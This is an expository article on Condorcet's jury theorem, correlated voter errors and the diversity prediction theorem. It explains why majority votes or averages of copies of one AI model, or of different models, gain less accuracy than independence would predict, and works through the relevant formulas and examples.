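# Jury theorems and shared errors among copies of one AI model

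## Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about how often a majority vote reaches the correct answer. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785 with juries and legislatures in mind. The theorem also bears on whether a majority vote of a hundred AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks) gets fewer cases wrong than a single agent does.

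If the theorem's premises hold, a majority vote is much more reliable than a single voter. For example, 101 voters who are each wrong 40% of the time produce a wrong majority only about 2% of the time. The most important premise is that the voters make their mistakes independently. It is also the premise most in doubt for AI agents, since a hundred agents may well be copies of a single model. Researchers still cite the theorem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) traces to it the common hope that several language models, voting together, will grade other models' answers reliably. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), which reviews uses of the theorem in AI safety, treats independence as a central concern for anyone basing a safety claim on such a vote.

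### Premises and conclusions

Barnett, in *The French Connection*, places Condorcet's book within a broader investigation of how people could be sure that the decisions of juries, legislators and voters are in fact correct. A vote here is a judgment about a matter of fact, such as whether the defendant committed the crime. In its modern form the theorem has four premises:

- There are two options, and exactly one of them is correct.
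- Every voter has the same probability $p$ of choosing the correct option, and $p$ is greater than one half. This probability is the voter's competence.
- The votes are independent.
- The group adopts whichever option gets more than half of the votes. (The number of voters, $n$, is odd, so there are no ties.)

It follows that a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and that the probability of the majority being right tends to 1 as the group grows. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) lists one more assumption, that the two options are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* omits this assumption, and the calculation below does not use it.

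Condorcet knew that this assembly was unusual in that its members have equal insight, vote in good faith and do not influence one another. Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* notes that a later part of the book covers voters who differ in competence, influence each other or act in bad faith. The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson continued the subject in 1837 with a study of criminal juries. According to *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983), interest then lapsed for more than a hundred years, and scholars forgot Condorcet's work in this area until Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958.

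### The arithmetic

Independence makes the calculation easy, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. Take one particular pattern of votes, in which $k$ named voters are right and the other $n-k$ are wrong. Its probability is $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, and there are $\binom{n}{k}$ patterns with the same number of right votes. Adding up every pattern in which more than half of the voters are right gives the accuracy of the majority:

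$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With three voters and $p = 0.6$, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, which makes 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, almost five percentage points better than a single voter. The same formula gives these accuracies for other groups:

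| Voters | $p$ = 0.4 | $p$ = 0.51 | $p$ = 0.6 | $p$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.515 | 0.648 | 0.896 |
| 9 | 0.267 | 0.525 | 0.733 | 0.980 |
| 101 | about 0.02 | about 0.58 | about 0.98 | above 0.999 |

Good voters need very little company. At $p = 0.8$, as Grofman and colleagues note, 13 of them already pass 0.99.

The improvement comes entirely from close votes. Add two voters to a group, and they can change the outcome only if a single vote separated the two sides. A majority that was wrong by one vote becomes right if both newcomers are right; a majority that was right by one vote becomes wrong if both are wrong. The difference between the probabilities of these two events is the net gain:

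$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{(n+1)/2}\,[p(1-p)]^{(n+1)/2}\,(2p-1)$$

For $p = 0.6$, going from one voter to three raises the majority's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, going from three to five raises it by 3.5, and going from seven to nine raises it by 2.3. Only the last factor, $2p-1$, can change sign. It is positive when $p$ is above one half, so every added pair of voters raises the majority's accuracy, which is the theorem's first conclusion. At $p = 0.4$ the factor is negative, so every added pair lowers it.

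The second conclusion rests on the law of large numbers, by which the share of successes over many independent trials settles near the probability of success in a single trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. On average a share $p$ of the votes is right, and the standard deviation of that share, a measure of how far it typically strays from its average, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With nine voters and $p = 0.6$, the standard deviation is about 0.16. This is larger than the 0.10 gap between 0.6 and one half, so a wrong majority is common. With 101 voters it is about 0.05, and the majority is wrong only when the share of right votes falls about two standard deviations below average.

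A majority needs many more voters to reach the same accuracy when each voter is only slightly better than chance. At $p = 0.51$ the margin over one half is a tenth as large as at 0.6, and the standard deviation of the share of correct votes shrinks only with the square root of the number of voters. It therefore takes roughly 10,000 voters at 0.51 to match the accuracy of 101 voters at 0.6.

When $p$ is 0.4, the share of correct votes settles near 0.4 as the number of voters grows, and the probability that the majority is wrong approaches 1. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, note that a voter who discovers that his judgments are worse than chance can reverse them. This works for a voter who tends to be wrong about all kinds of cases, but not for one who is generally right and wrong about a kind of case that nobody has identified in advance. The second kind of error is the more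 troublesome one in what follows.

The theorem is less sensitive to the assumption that voters are equally competent. Owen and colleagues proved that as a group of independent voters grows, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 if average competence is above one half and to 0 if it is below. In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when average competence is above one half. For example, one voter who is always right and two who are each right 28% of the time have an average competence of 0.52, but their majority is right with probability only 0.4816, because at least one of the weaker voters must also be right. When competence varies, enlarging a group can also make it less accurate if the added voters are weaker.

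Unequal competence is hardly a problem for copies of one AI model, which are about as equal in competence as voters can be. But the similarity that makes them equal also raises a worry about shared errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that group members with the same background, information and reasoning should be equally competent, and the judgments of such members tend to be wrong together.

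### What independence requires

Two votes are independent if, given the true answer, one voter's mistake makes the other's neither more nor less likely. This has little to do with how often the voters agree. Two independent voters who are each right 90% of the time are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they agree in 82%. If they were both wrong in 6% of cases, their votes would not be independent, although each voter would still be right 90% of the time.

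The words "given the true answer" are a modern refinement. The classical form of Condorcet's theorem requires the voters' successes to be independent unconditionally, which Dietrich and Spiekermann explain is too strong a requirement, because one answer is often easier to recognise than the other. Suppose that jurors are right 90% of the time when the defendant is guilty and 60% of the time when the defendant is innocent, and that half of all defendants are guilty. A juror is then wrong in 25% of cases overall. But if one juror was wrong, the defendant was probably innocent (80%), which raises the chance that a second juror was wrong to 34%. The jurors' errors are correlated only because they all depend on whether the defendant is guilty. Given the true answer, the errors are independent, and the theorem holds provided that jurors are right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty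 and when the defendant is innocent.

A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the votes may still not be independent, because anything that influences both can make them wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared surroundings. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in security camera footage. Most jurors will convict even if each watches the footage in a separate room. One juror's mistake is then a sign that the evidence was misleading, and so that the next juror made the same mistake. A hot courtroom can also dull every juror at once, even though it has no bearing on who committed the crime.

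One might repeat the repair by also holding the footage fixed. Among cases with footage this misleading, the remaining causes of difference between jurors, such as a moment's inattention, may well be independent. But in those cases each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence premise fails and adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Holding fixed more of the common causes makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it less plausible that voters are competent in every remaining class of cases. They conclude that the two premises are almost never justified together, so even an enormous group can remain fallible.

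### Copies of a language model as voters

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. The developer sets the weights through training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Further training adjusts them until it answers questions usefully. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

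A copy is one running instance of the model. Companies serve many users at once by loading the same weights onto many machines. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, says that the model file never changes once loaded and that every server runs the same file with the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). Two copies can differ in their context, which is all the text that a copy is working from, including its instructions, the question, any documents and whatever it has written so far. They also differ through sampling randomness. The program usually draws the next piece of text at random according to the probabilities the model calculates, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. When it is very low, the program nearly always picks the most likely piece.

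Suppose 101 copies of a model answer the same yes-or-no question, with the same instructions and no communication. Their random draws are independent, like the votes in Condorcet's jury, but identical weights and contexts give every copy the same probability of answering that question correctly. The majority is almost certain to be right if that probability is 0.9 and almost certain to be wrong if it is 0.1. Adding copies reduces the effect of unlucky draws, so the majority shows more reliably which answer the model is more likely to give, but this doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct.

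A model can be right on most questions and still have many questions of the second kind. If someone sees one copy get a question wrong and does not know which kind of question it is, they have good reason to expect that the other copies got it wrong too. The copies are therefore not independent jurors by the definition above. Their shared weights have the same effect as the misleading footage, but on every question the copies answer rather than in a single trial.

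Giving copies of one model different contexts can make their errors somewhat less correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a system that classifies the speakers in recordings of city council meetings by a majority vote of three classifiers, all of which use the same underlying model. One classifier uses a fixed set of examples, and the other two receive the material in different ways. Individually, they were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point more than the best single classifier. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94.3% of the time, a gain of between seven and eight points. The paper acknowledges that sharing a model violates the independence assumption and interprets the result as weak positive correlation between the classifiers,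 but a shortfall this large suggests that their mistakes overlapped a good deal.

Replacing the copies with entirely different models removes the shared weights but not every common cause. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes that language models often make errors on the same cases, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found a severe lack of independence among nine models from seven families.

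## What happens when voters' errors share a cause

When voters tend to be wrong about the same cases, each extra voter helps less than Condorcet's formula predicts, and beyond some point extra voters hardly help at all. The error correlation measures how strongly the errors overlap. It determines how many independent votes a group is worth, in a sense defined below, but how often the majority is right also depends on what makes the errors overlap.

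### The effective number of votes

Each vote scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with the true answer held fixed. A vote that is right with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. The covariance of two such votes is the probability that both are right minus $p^2$, which is what that probability would be if the votes were independent. Dividing the covariance by $p(1-p)$ gives the error correlation $r$, which is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together. Two voters who are each right 90% of the time and both wrong in 6% of cases, like the pair in the previous section, are both right in 86% of cases. Their error correlation is therefore (0.86 − 0.81)/0.09, or about 0.56.

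The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. With $n$ voters there are $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances. If $S$ is the number of right votes and every pair has the same error correlation,

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = n\,p(1-p) + n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p).$$

Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average vote, which is the share of votes that are right:

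$$\mathrm{Var}(S/n) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

With $r = 0$ this is the variance from Condorcet's case, and it shrinks to nothing as the group grows. With positive $r$ it shrinks only to $r\,p(1-p)$, because the number of pairs grows as fast as the $n^2$ in the denominator. Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. A group of $m$ independent voters would have variance $p(1-p)/m$, so the correlated group has the same spread as an independent group of size

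$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

This is the effective number of votes. For positive $r$ it rises towards $1/r$ as voters join and never exceeds it:

| Voters | $r$ = 0.01 | $r$ = 0.1 | $r$ = 0.4 | $r$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 101 | 50.5 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the number of independent voters that a large group is worth. At $r = 0.1$, 101 voters are worth about nine independent ones, and as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a thousand are worth about ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources of numerical estimates is worth a smaller number of independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the formula above to language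 models that judge other models' answers, using the average correlation over all pairs of judges.

The ceiling comes from the assumption that every new voter is as strongly correlated with all the existing voters as they are with one another. Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, contrasts this with voters arranged in a line, where the correlation is $\gamma$ between neighbours, $\gamma^2$ between voters two places apart, and so on. As the line gets longer, the design effect approaches $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. Even with $\gamma = 0.8$ this is 9, so 900 voters count as about 100 independent ones and 9,000 as about 1,000. Such a group needs more voters than an independent one, but the number of independent voters it is equivalent to can grow without limit.

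If voters' errors were negatively correlated, a group would be worth more than the same number of independent voters, because each voter would tend to err when the others are right. In a large group, the average correlation can be only slightly negative. The variance of the vote total can't be negative, so the average correlation among $n$ voters is at least $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.01 for 101 voters.

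### Equal correlations, different majorities

It is tempting to read the majority's accuracy straight off the effective number of votes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this for teams of language-model agents by treating the number of right votes as normally distributed, that is, as following the bell curve. The chance of a right majority is then approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{p-1/2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}}\right),$$

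where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1) falls below $x$. Zhu took the same step for very large groups and described it as abusing the central limit theorem, the result that normally justifies the bell curve. The theorem doesn't cover voters who all share one positive correlation. Zhu still thought the answer reasonable. At a correlation of 0.7, it puts the most that voting can gain over a typical single voter at a little over four percentage points.

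The approximation can go badly wrong, because the variance measures how widely the share of right votes spreads but not how often it falls below one half. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed every way in which three classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) could each be right on exactly six of ten cases. There are 28. In three of them the dependence between every pair is identical: any two classifiers are both right on four cases and both wrong on two, which makes $r$ about 0.17. The cases divide up like this:

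| Number of classifiers right | First pattern | Second pattern | Third pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 cases | 3 cases | 4 cases |
| Two | 6 cases | 3 cases | none |
| One | none | 3 cases | 6 cases |
| None | 2 cases | 1 case | none |
| Majority right | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The effective number of votes is 2.25 in all three patterns. In the first, most cases get two right votes, just enough for a correct majority, and many of the errors fall in two cases that all three classifiers get wrong. In the third, four cases get three right votes, one more than they need, and the other six get only one, which is one too few. The majority is then right 40% of the time, although each classifier is right 60% of the time.

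The same thing can happen in a larger group. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model, due to Boland and colleagues, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. Suppose the leader and all independent votes are right 80% of the time, and followers copy with probability 0.3. Each follower is then right with probability 0.86 when the leader is right and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 when the leader is wrong. Both are above one half, so the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right in either case, even though the correlation between followers is 0.09 and the effective number of votes can't exceed about 11. If the copying probability rises to 0.4, each follower is right with probability only 0.48 when the leader is wrong. The majority is then almost certain to be wrong whenever the leader is, which is 20% of the time, although the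 correlation has only risen to 0.16. The majority starts to share the leader's errors when the copying probability exceeds $1-1/(2p)$, where $p$ is the probability that an independent vote is right. Here that threshold is 0.375.

So a limit on the effective number of votes doesn't by itself imply that the majority in a large group keeps making mistakes. How often it does depends on the shared cause.

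### A model with one shared cause

The opinion leader is one example of a general pattern. Once the shared cause is fixed, the votes are independent, and each is right with some probability $q$ that depends on the cause. In a large group, the share of right votes is close to $q$, so the majority is almost certainly right when $q$ is above one half and almost certainly wrong when it is below. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is wrong therefore approaches the proportion of cases in which the shared cause puts $q$ below one half. *Odds Law* notes that, by a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, any unlimited supply of interchangeable voters behaves this way.

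What remains is to choose how $q$ varies from case to case. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which deals with trading signals from language models, draws it from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. This gives an exact formula for three votes:

$$M(r) = \frac{p\,\bigl(p+r(1-p)\bigr)\bigl(3-2p+r(2p-1)\bigr)}{1+r}.$$

When $p = 0.8$, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time at $r = 0$ but only 82.5% of the time at $r = 0.4$, so the correlation removes about three quarters of the gain from voting. When $p = 0.6$ and the correlation is that of the three patterns above, the formula gives a majority accuracy of 63%.

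A more common choice is the one-factor model, which credit analysts use, under the name of the Vasicek model, for loans that default together. Li and Hai apply it to AI voters in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. Behind each yes-or-no vote the model assumes a continuous score, which one can think of as the pull towards the wrong answer. It has a part that all the voters share and a part private to each:

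$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i.$$

$W$ and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent standard normal variables. $W$ is the same for every voter in a given case, and might stand for misleading evidence or a trick in the question. The square roots make the variance of each score $\rho + (1-\rho) = 1$ and the correlation between any two scores, called the latent correlation, $\rho$. A voter is wrong when the score exceeds a threshold $t$. If the voter is right with probability $p$, then $t = \Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. For $p = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.84.

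Now suppose the shared part takes the value $w$. A voter is right if the private part is small enough, that is, if $\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i \le t - \sqrt{\rho}\,w$. This has probability

$$q(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\sqrt{\rho}\,w}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right),$$

which is below one half exactly when $w$ is greater than $t/\sqrt{\rho}$. The error of an infinitely large majority is the probability that $W$ is that large:

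$$\Pr\!\left(W > \frac{t}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

For voters who are each right 80% of the time, this comes to:

| Latent correlation $\rho$ | Error correlation $r$ of the votes | Ceiling on the effective number of votes | Error of an infinitely large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 6 | 6% |
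| 0.59 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

Li and Hai measured a latent correlation of about 0.59 between models from different families. At that level, even an unlimited number of voters would remove less than a third of the errors a single voter makes. Most of the benefit comes from the first nine voters, which are equivalent to 2.3 independent voters, and adding more can raise that figure only to 2.8.

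At the same correlation, majority voting reduces error by a larger proportion when the individual voters are more accurate. With $\rho = 0.59$ and infinitely many voters, the majority is still wrong 37% of the time if each voter is wrong 40% of the time, but only 1.6% of the time if each is wrong 5% of the time. More accurate voters are further from the threshold, so only a rarer and more extreme shared cause can push most of them over it.

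The row for $\rho = 0.3$ has the same error correlation, 0.16, as the group whose members copied their leader with probability 0.4. The majority is wrong in 6% of cases for $\rho = 0.3$ and in 20% for the group with a leader. The normal approximation gives about 3% for both.

The first two columns of the table are easy to confuse. The latent correlation $\rho$ describes the voters' assumed scores, while the error correlation $r$ describes their counted votes. The error correlation is smaller because a vote records only which side of the threshold a score fell on, so two voters with similar scores can still vote differently. The conversion between them depends on competence. At $p = 0.5$ it is $r = (2/\pi)\arcsin\rho$, so a latent correlation of 0.59 becomes an error correlation of about 0.40. At $p = 0.8$ it becomes 0.36. Putting the latent figure into the formula for the effective number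 of votes gives a ceiling of 1.7, instead of the correct 2.5 at $p = 0.5$ or 2.8 at $p = 0.8$. Researchers who report a latent correlation have usually calculated it from counted votes by assuming normally distributed scores, so the accuracy of their figure depends on that assumption.

Li and Hai prove that, in the one-factor model, every rule that uses only the votes leaves some error however large the group, provided that errors are correlated both when the right answer is yes and when it is no. Correlation also weakens a unanimity requirement, which is a natural precaution when a wrong approval would do serious harm. If three independent reviewers each wrongly approve 20% of bad proposals, all three approve only 0.8% of them. With an error correlation of 0.4, the beta model puts this at 6.8%. If errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, near-unanimous approval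 may be weaker evidence for a proposal than a smaller majority, because it is more likely to come from a shared mistake.

### Jury theorems for dependent voters

Some jury theorists hold that dependence between voters slows Condorcet's convergence without stopping it. Ladha (1992) showed that majority vote in a large group is still reliable if the average covariance between voters is small enough, and used the result to argue for free speech, which exposes voters to different opinions. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extends this to many other voting rules and to questions with more than two answers. His central condition is that the average covariance between voters' errors tends to zero as the group grows.

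For a yes-or-no vote, this follows from the variance formula and Chebyshev's inequality. The chance that the share of right votes falls to one half or lower is at most the variance of that share divided by $(p-1/2)^2$. If the average covariance shrinks to zero as the group grows, so does the variance, and so does the majority's chance of error. This can happen even when some voters are strongly correlated. Suppose that 1,000 people live in households of ten and that each household always votes as a block. The group then has 100 effective votes. With 10,000 people it has 1,000, and the number keeps growing with the population. Pivato proves a similar result for social networks in which only neighbours are correlated, provided that the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population. A vanishing average covariance is sufficient but not necessary, since the voters who copied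 their leader 30% of the time did not meet that condition and their majority still converged on the truth.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that in Condorcet's model the truth affects each juror separately, as if every new juror brought a new piece of evidence. In a courtroom, the truth produces one body of evidence, and all the jurors base their votes on it.

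They therefore assume that jurors' votes are independent given the evidence rather than given the truth. They also redefine competence as being more likely than not to reach the ideal interpretation of each body of evidence, which is the verdict that the best possible reader would reach without knowing the truth. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority matches the ideal interpretation approaches 1. But the ideal interpretation of misleading evidence is wrong, so the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If evidence misleads in 5% of cases and each juror reaches the ideal interpretation 80% of the time, a single juror is right 77% of the time, and a jury's accuracy approaches 95% as it grows.

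The same limit applies to how much anyone should trust a unanimous jury. If a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and twelve jurors with competence 0.6 all vote to convict, the probability of guilt in Condorcet's model is over 99%. If the evidence points the wrong way in 10% of cases, Dietrich and List's formula gives 89%. More votes to convict can't raise that past 90%, so a court that requires 95% certainty could never convict on such evidence.

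Dietrich and Spiekermann generalise this from evidence to every common cause of the votes. With all of those causes held fixed, voters are more likely to be wrong than right in some cases, so they replace Condorcet's competence premise with a weaker one called tendency to competence. It requires a competence of 0.6 to be at least as common across cases as one of 0.4, a competence of 0.7 at least as common as one of 0.3, and so on for every such pair. The majority's accuracy then still rises with group size, but towards a limit below 1 unless voters are competent in every case. The limit is the proportion of cases in which the common causes favour the truth, plus half the proportion in which they favour neither answer. The one-factor model meets this premise whenever $p$ is above one half, and its remaining error is the gap between that limit and 1.

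They conclude that the infallibility of large groups is untenable, even as an idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows one possible exception, in which every voter gathers private evidence influenced only by the truth. Its example is doctors who each run their own test on the same patient, but even here the patient's physiology could make all the tests unreliable.

### Which conditions copies of one model meet

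Copies of one model that have the same context and don't communicate satisfy two of these premises almost exactly: equal competence, and independence given the common causes. Human jurors can satisfy them only approximately.

Copies of one model don't meet the condition that would preserve convergence. Their average covariance doesn't fall as more are added, because each new copy is as correlated with the existing copies as they are with one another. In the earlier example, every new copy would join the same household. The correlation is also high. When Li and Hai repeatedly asked single models the same questions, the typical latent correlation was close to 1.

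Dietrich and List's limit overstates how accurate a majority of copies can be. Their jurors share the evidence but misread it in different ways, so a large jury corrects the misreadings. Copies share both the evidence and the weights they use to interpret it. If those weights make one copy likely to misread a document, every copy is equally likely to misread it, and the majority settles on the misreading even when the evidence is clear.

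Whether copies satisfy tendency to competence, and so whether voting helps, depends on the model and the questions. One model might answer correctly with probability 0.9 on four fifths of the questions and 0.1 on the rest. A single copy is then right 74% of the time, and a large majority 80%. Another model might always be right on 40% of the questions but be right with probability only 0.4 on the others. A single copy is then right 64% of the time, a majority of three 61%, and a majority of 101 about 41%. Both models are right more often than not, so a user who knew only their overall accuracy could not tell that voting makes the first more accurate and the second less accurate.

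Giving the copies different contexts partly solves this problem. If each copy runs its own experiment or searches different documents, some of its error becomes independent of the others' errors, and voting can average that part out. The copies are then more like doctors who each run a separate test, except that the same weights determine which tests the copies run and how they interpret the results.

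## The diversity prediction theorem and the crowd that guessed an ox's weight

When the answer to a question is a number, a group can average its members' guesses instead of voting. The best-known example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the tickets and analysed them in *Vox Populi* (1907). He discarded 13 of the about 800 tickets as defective or illegible. The middle guess, or median, of the remaining 787 was 1,207 lb. The dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb, so the median was 9 lb too high, an error of 0.8%. Half of the guesses fell outside the range from 1,162 to 1,236 lb, so a typical visitor did worse than the median.

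Galton chose the median because a majority of the visitors would have rejected any other figure as too low or too high. Modern accounts usually quote the mean. James Surowiecki, whose book *The Wisdom of Crowds* made the contest famous, wrote on Econlib (2007) that Galton did calculate the mean and got 1,197 lb. According to Overcoming Bias' *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?*, Galton reported the mean only in response to a question and never argued for its use. Wallis, in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, later corrected some small errors in the figures, including the weight of the ox, which was 1,197 lb, exactly the mean guess.

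The crowd was knowledgeable. In a reply to Galton, *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* (1907), F. H. Perry-Coste suspected that the great majority of entrants were butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle.

### The theorem and its proof

The diversity prediction theorem relates the error of a mean guess to the errors of the individual guesses. Call the guesses $x_1, \dots, x_n$, their mean $\bar{x}$ and the true value $\theta$. Then

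$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

The left side is the squared error of the mean guess. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the guesses. The second is the prediction diversity, the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean.

To prove it, split each individual error into two parts, $x_i-\theta = (x_i-\bar{x}) + (\bar{x}-\theta)$, and square both sides:

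$$(x_i-\theta)^2 = (x_i-\bar{x})^2 + 2(x_i-\bar{x})(\bar{x}-\theta) + (\bar{x}-\theta)^2.$$

When we average over all the guesses, the middle term disappears because the differences $x_i-\bar{x}$ add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives the theorem. *Soft Learning* (2026) gives a similar proof for weighted averages.

In Galton's contest the mean had no error, so the average individual squared error equaled the prediction diversity. Galton estimated that a single guess had an even chance of missing the median by more than 37 lb. If the guesses followed a bell curve, their diversity was about 3,000 squared pounds.

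*Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) introduced the identity to machine learning, where researchers often average the outputs of several neural networks. The paper called the diversity term "ambiguity". Researchers can measure this term on cases whose answers nobody knows, because it does not involve the true value. The social scientist Scott Page gave the identity its present name in his 2007 book *The Difference*.

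Suppose the true value is 50. Three near-identical copies of one model guess 60, 62 and 61, and three different models guess 60, 38 and 58:

| | Near-identical copies | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean guess | 61 | 52 |
| Average individual squared error | 121.7 | 102.7 |
| Prediction diversity | 0.7 | 98.7 |
| Squared error of the mean | 121 | 4 |

The individual errors are similar in size in both groups, but the mean of the different models is far more accurate than the mean of the copies. It is also more accurate than any of the different models alone, although the theorem guarantees only that a group's mean has a squared error no larger than its members' average squared error. The copies' mean is slightly less accurate than the best copy, whose squared error is 100.

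### When diversity helps

The identity holds for any set of numbers, so it is not evidence that diversity helps. Making the guesses more diverse usually changes the average individual error too. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, makes this point and cites forecasting data in which groups with more widely spread estimates had larger errors.

Random noise shows how diversity can rise while accuracy falls. Add to each of $n$ guesses an independent random number with mean 0 and variance $s$. On average, this raises each individual squared error by $s$. The mean of the $n$ random numbers has variance $s/n$, so the prediction diversity rises by slightly less than $s$, namely $s(1-1/n)$. The squared error of the group's mean therefore rises by

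$$s - s\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{s}{n}.$$

With $s = 90$, the diversity of the copies in the table would rise from 0.7 to 60.7, and the squared error of their mean would rise from 121 to 151. In a very large group the noise adds almost nothing to this error, but it never reduces it.

Diversity is useful only when some guesses are too high and others too low. Suppose the true value is 50. Guesses of 60 and 38 miss by 10 and 12, but their mean, 49, misses by only 1. Guesses of 60 and 62 also miss by 10 and 12, but their mean misses by 11, the same as their average miss. This happens whenever all the guesses are on the same side of the truth. The identity can still show a large gain, because squaring gives big misses extra weight. For guesses of 50 and 70, the average squared error is 200 and the squared error of the mean is 100, even though the mean misses by 10, the same as the average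 miss of the two guesses.

### Shared errors in numerical estimates

Prediction diversity can't reveal an error that every member shares. If each of the different models in the table guessed 8 higher, their diversity would still be 98.7, but the squared error of their mean would rise from 4 to 100.

The bias-variance-covariance decomposition gives shared errors terms of their own. It treats each guess as one draw from everything the guesser might have said. The guesser's bias is the average error over those draws, and the variance measures how much the draws scatter. The expected squared error of the mean guess is then

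$$\bar{b}^2 + \frac{\bar{v}}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\bar{c},$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the members' average bias, $\bar{v}$ their average variance and $\bar{c}$ the average covariance between pairs. Only the middle term shrinks to nothing as the group grows. If all members have variance $v$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the last two terms add up to $v$ divided by the effective number of votes from the previous section. For example, a single model with a bias of 6 and a variance of 64 has an expected squared error of 100. With $r = 0.5$, averaging five such models reduces it to 74.4, and averaging any number can't reduce it below 68. If half of the models had a bias of −6 instead, the biases would cancel and the limit would be 32.

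Whether an error shared by copies of one model counts as bias or covariance depends on whether we consider one question or many. On a single question, copies with the same context make independent random draws, so their covariance is zero and the shared error is all bias. Over many questions, the model may be too high on some and too low on others, so that its overall bias is near zero and the shared error appears as covariance. Averaging the copies' answers to each question can therefore help very little, even if the model is right on average across questions.

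Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found this on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten. Qwen3-8B had almost no overall bias, but averaging five of its answers reduced its error by only 2.2%. Across ten small models, systematic error made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging even an unlimited number of copies could remove only about 13% of it. In practice, averaging reduced the typical size of the error by about 6%. At higher temperatures, the four models tested gave answers to each question that were 30–70% more spread out, but their accuracy hardly changed, as expected from the noise argument.

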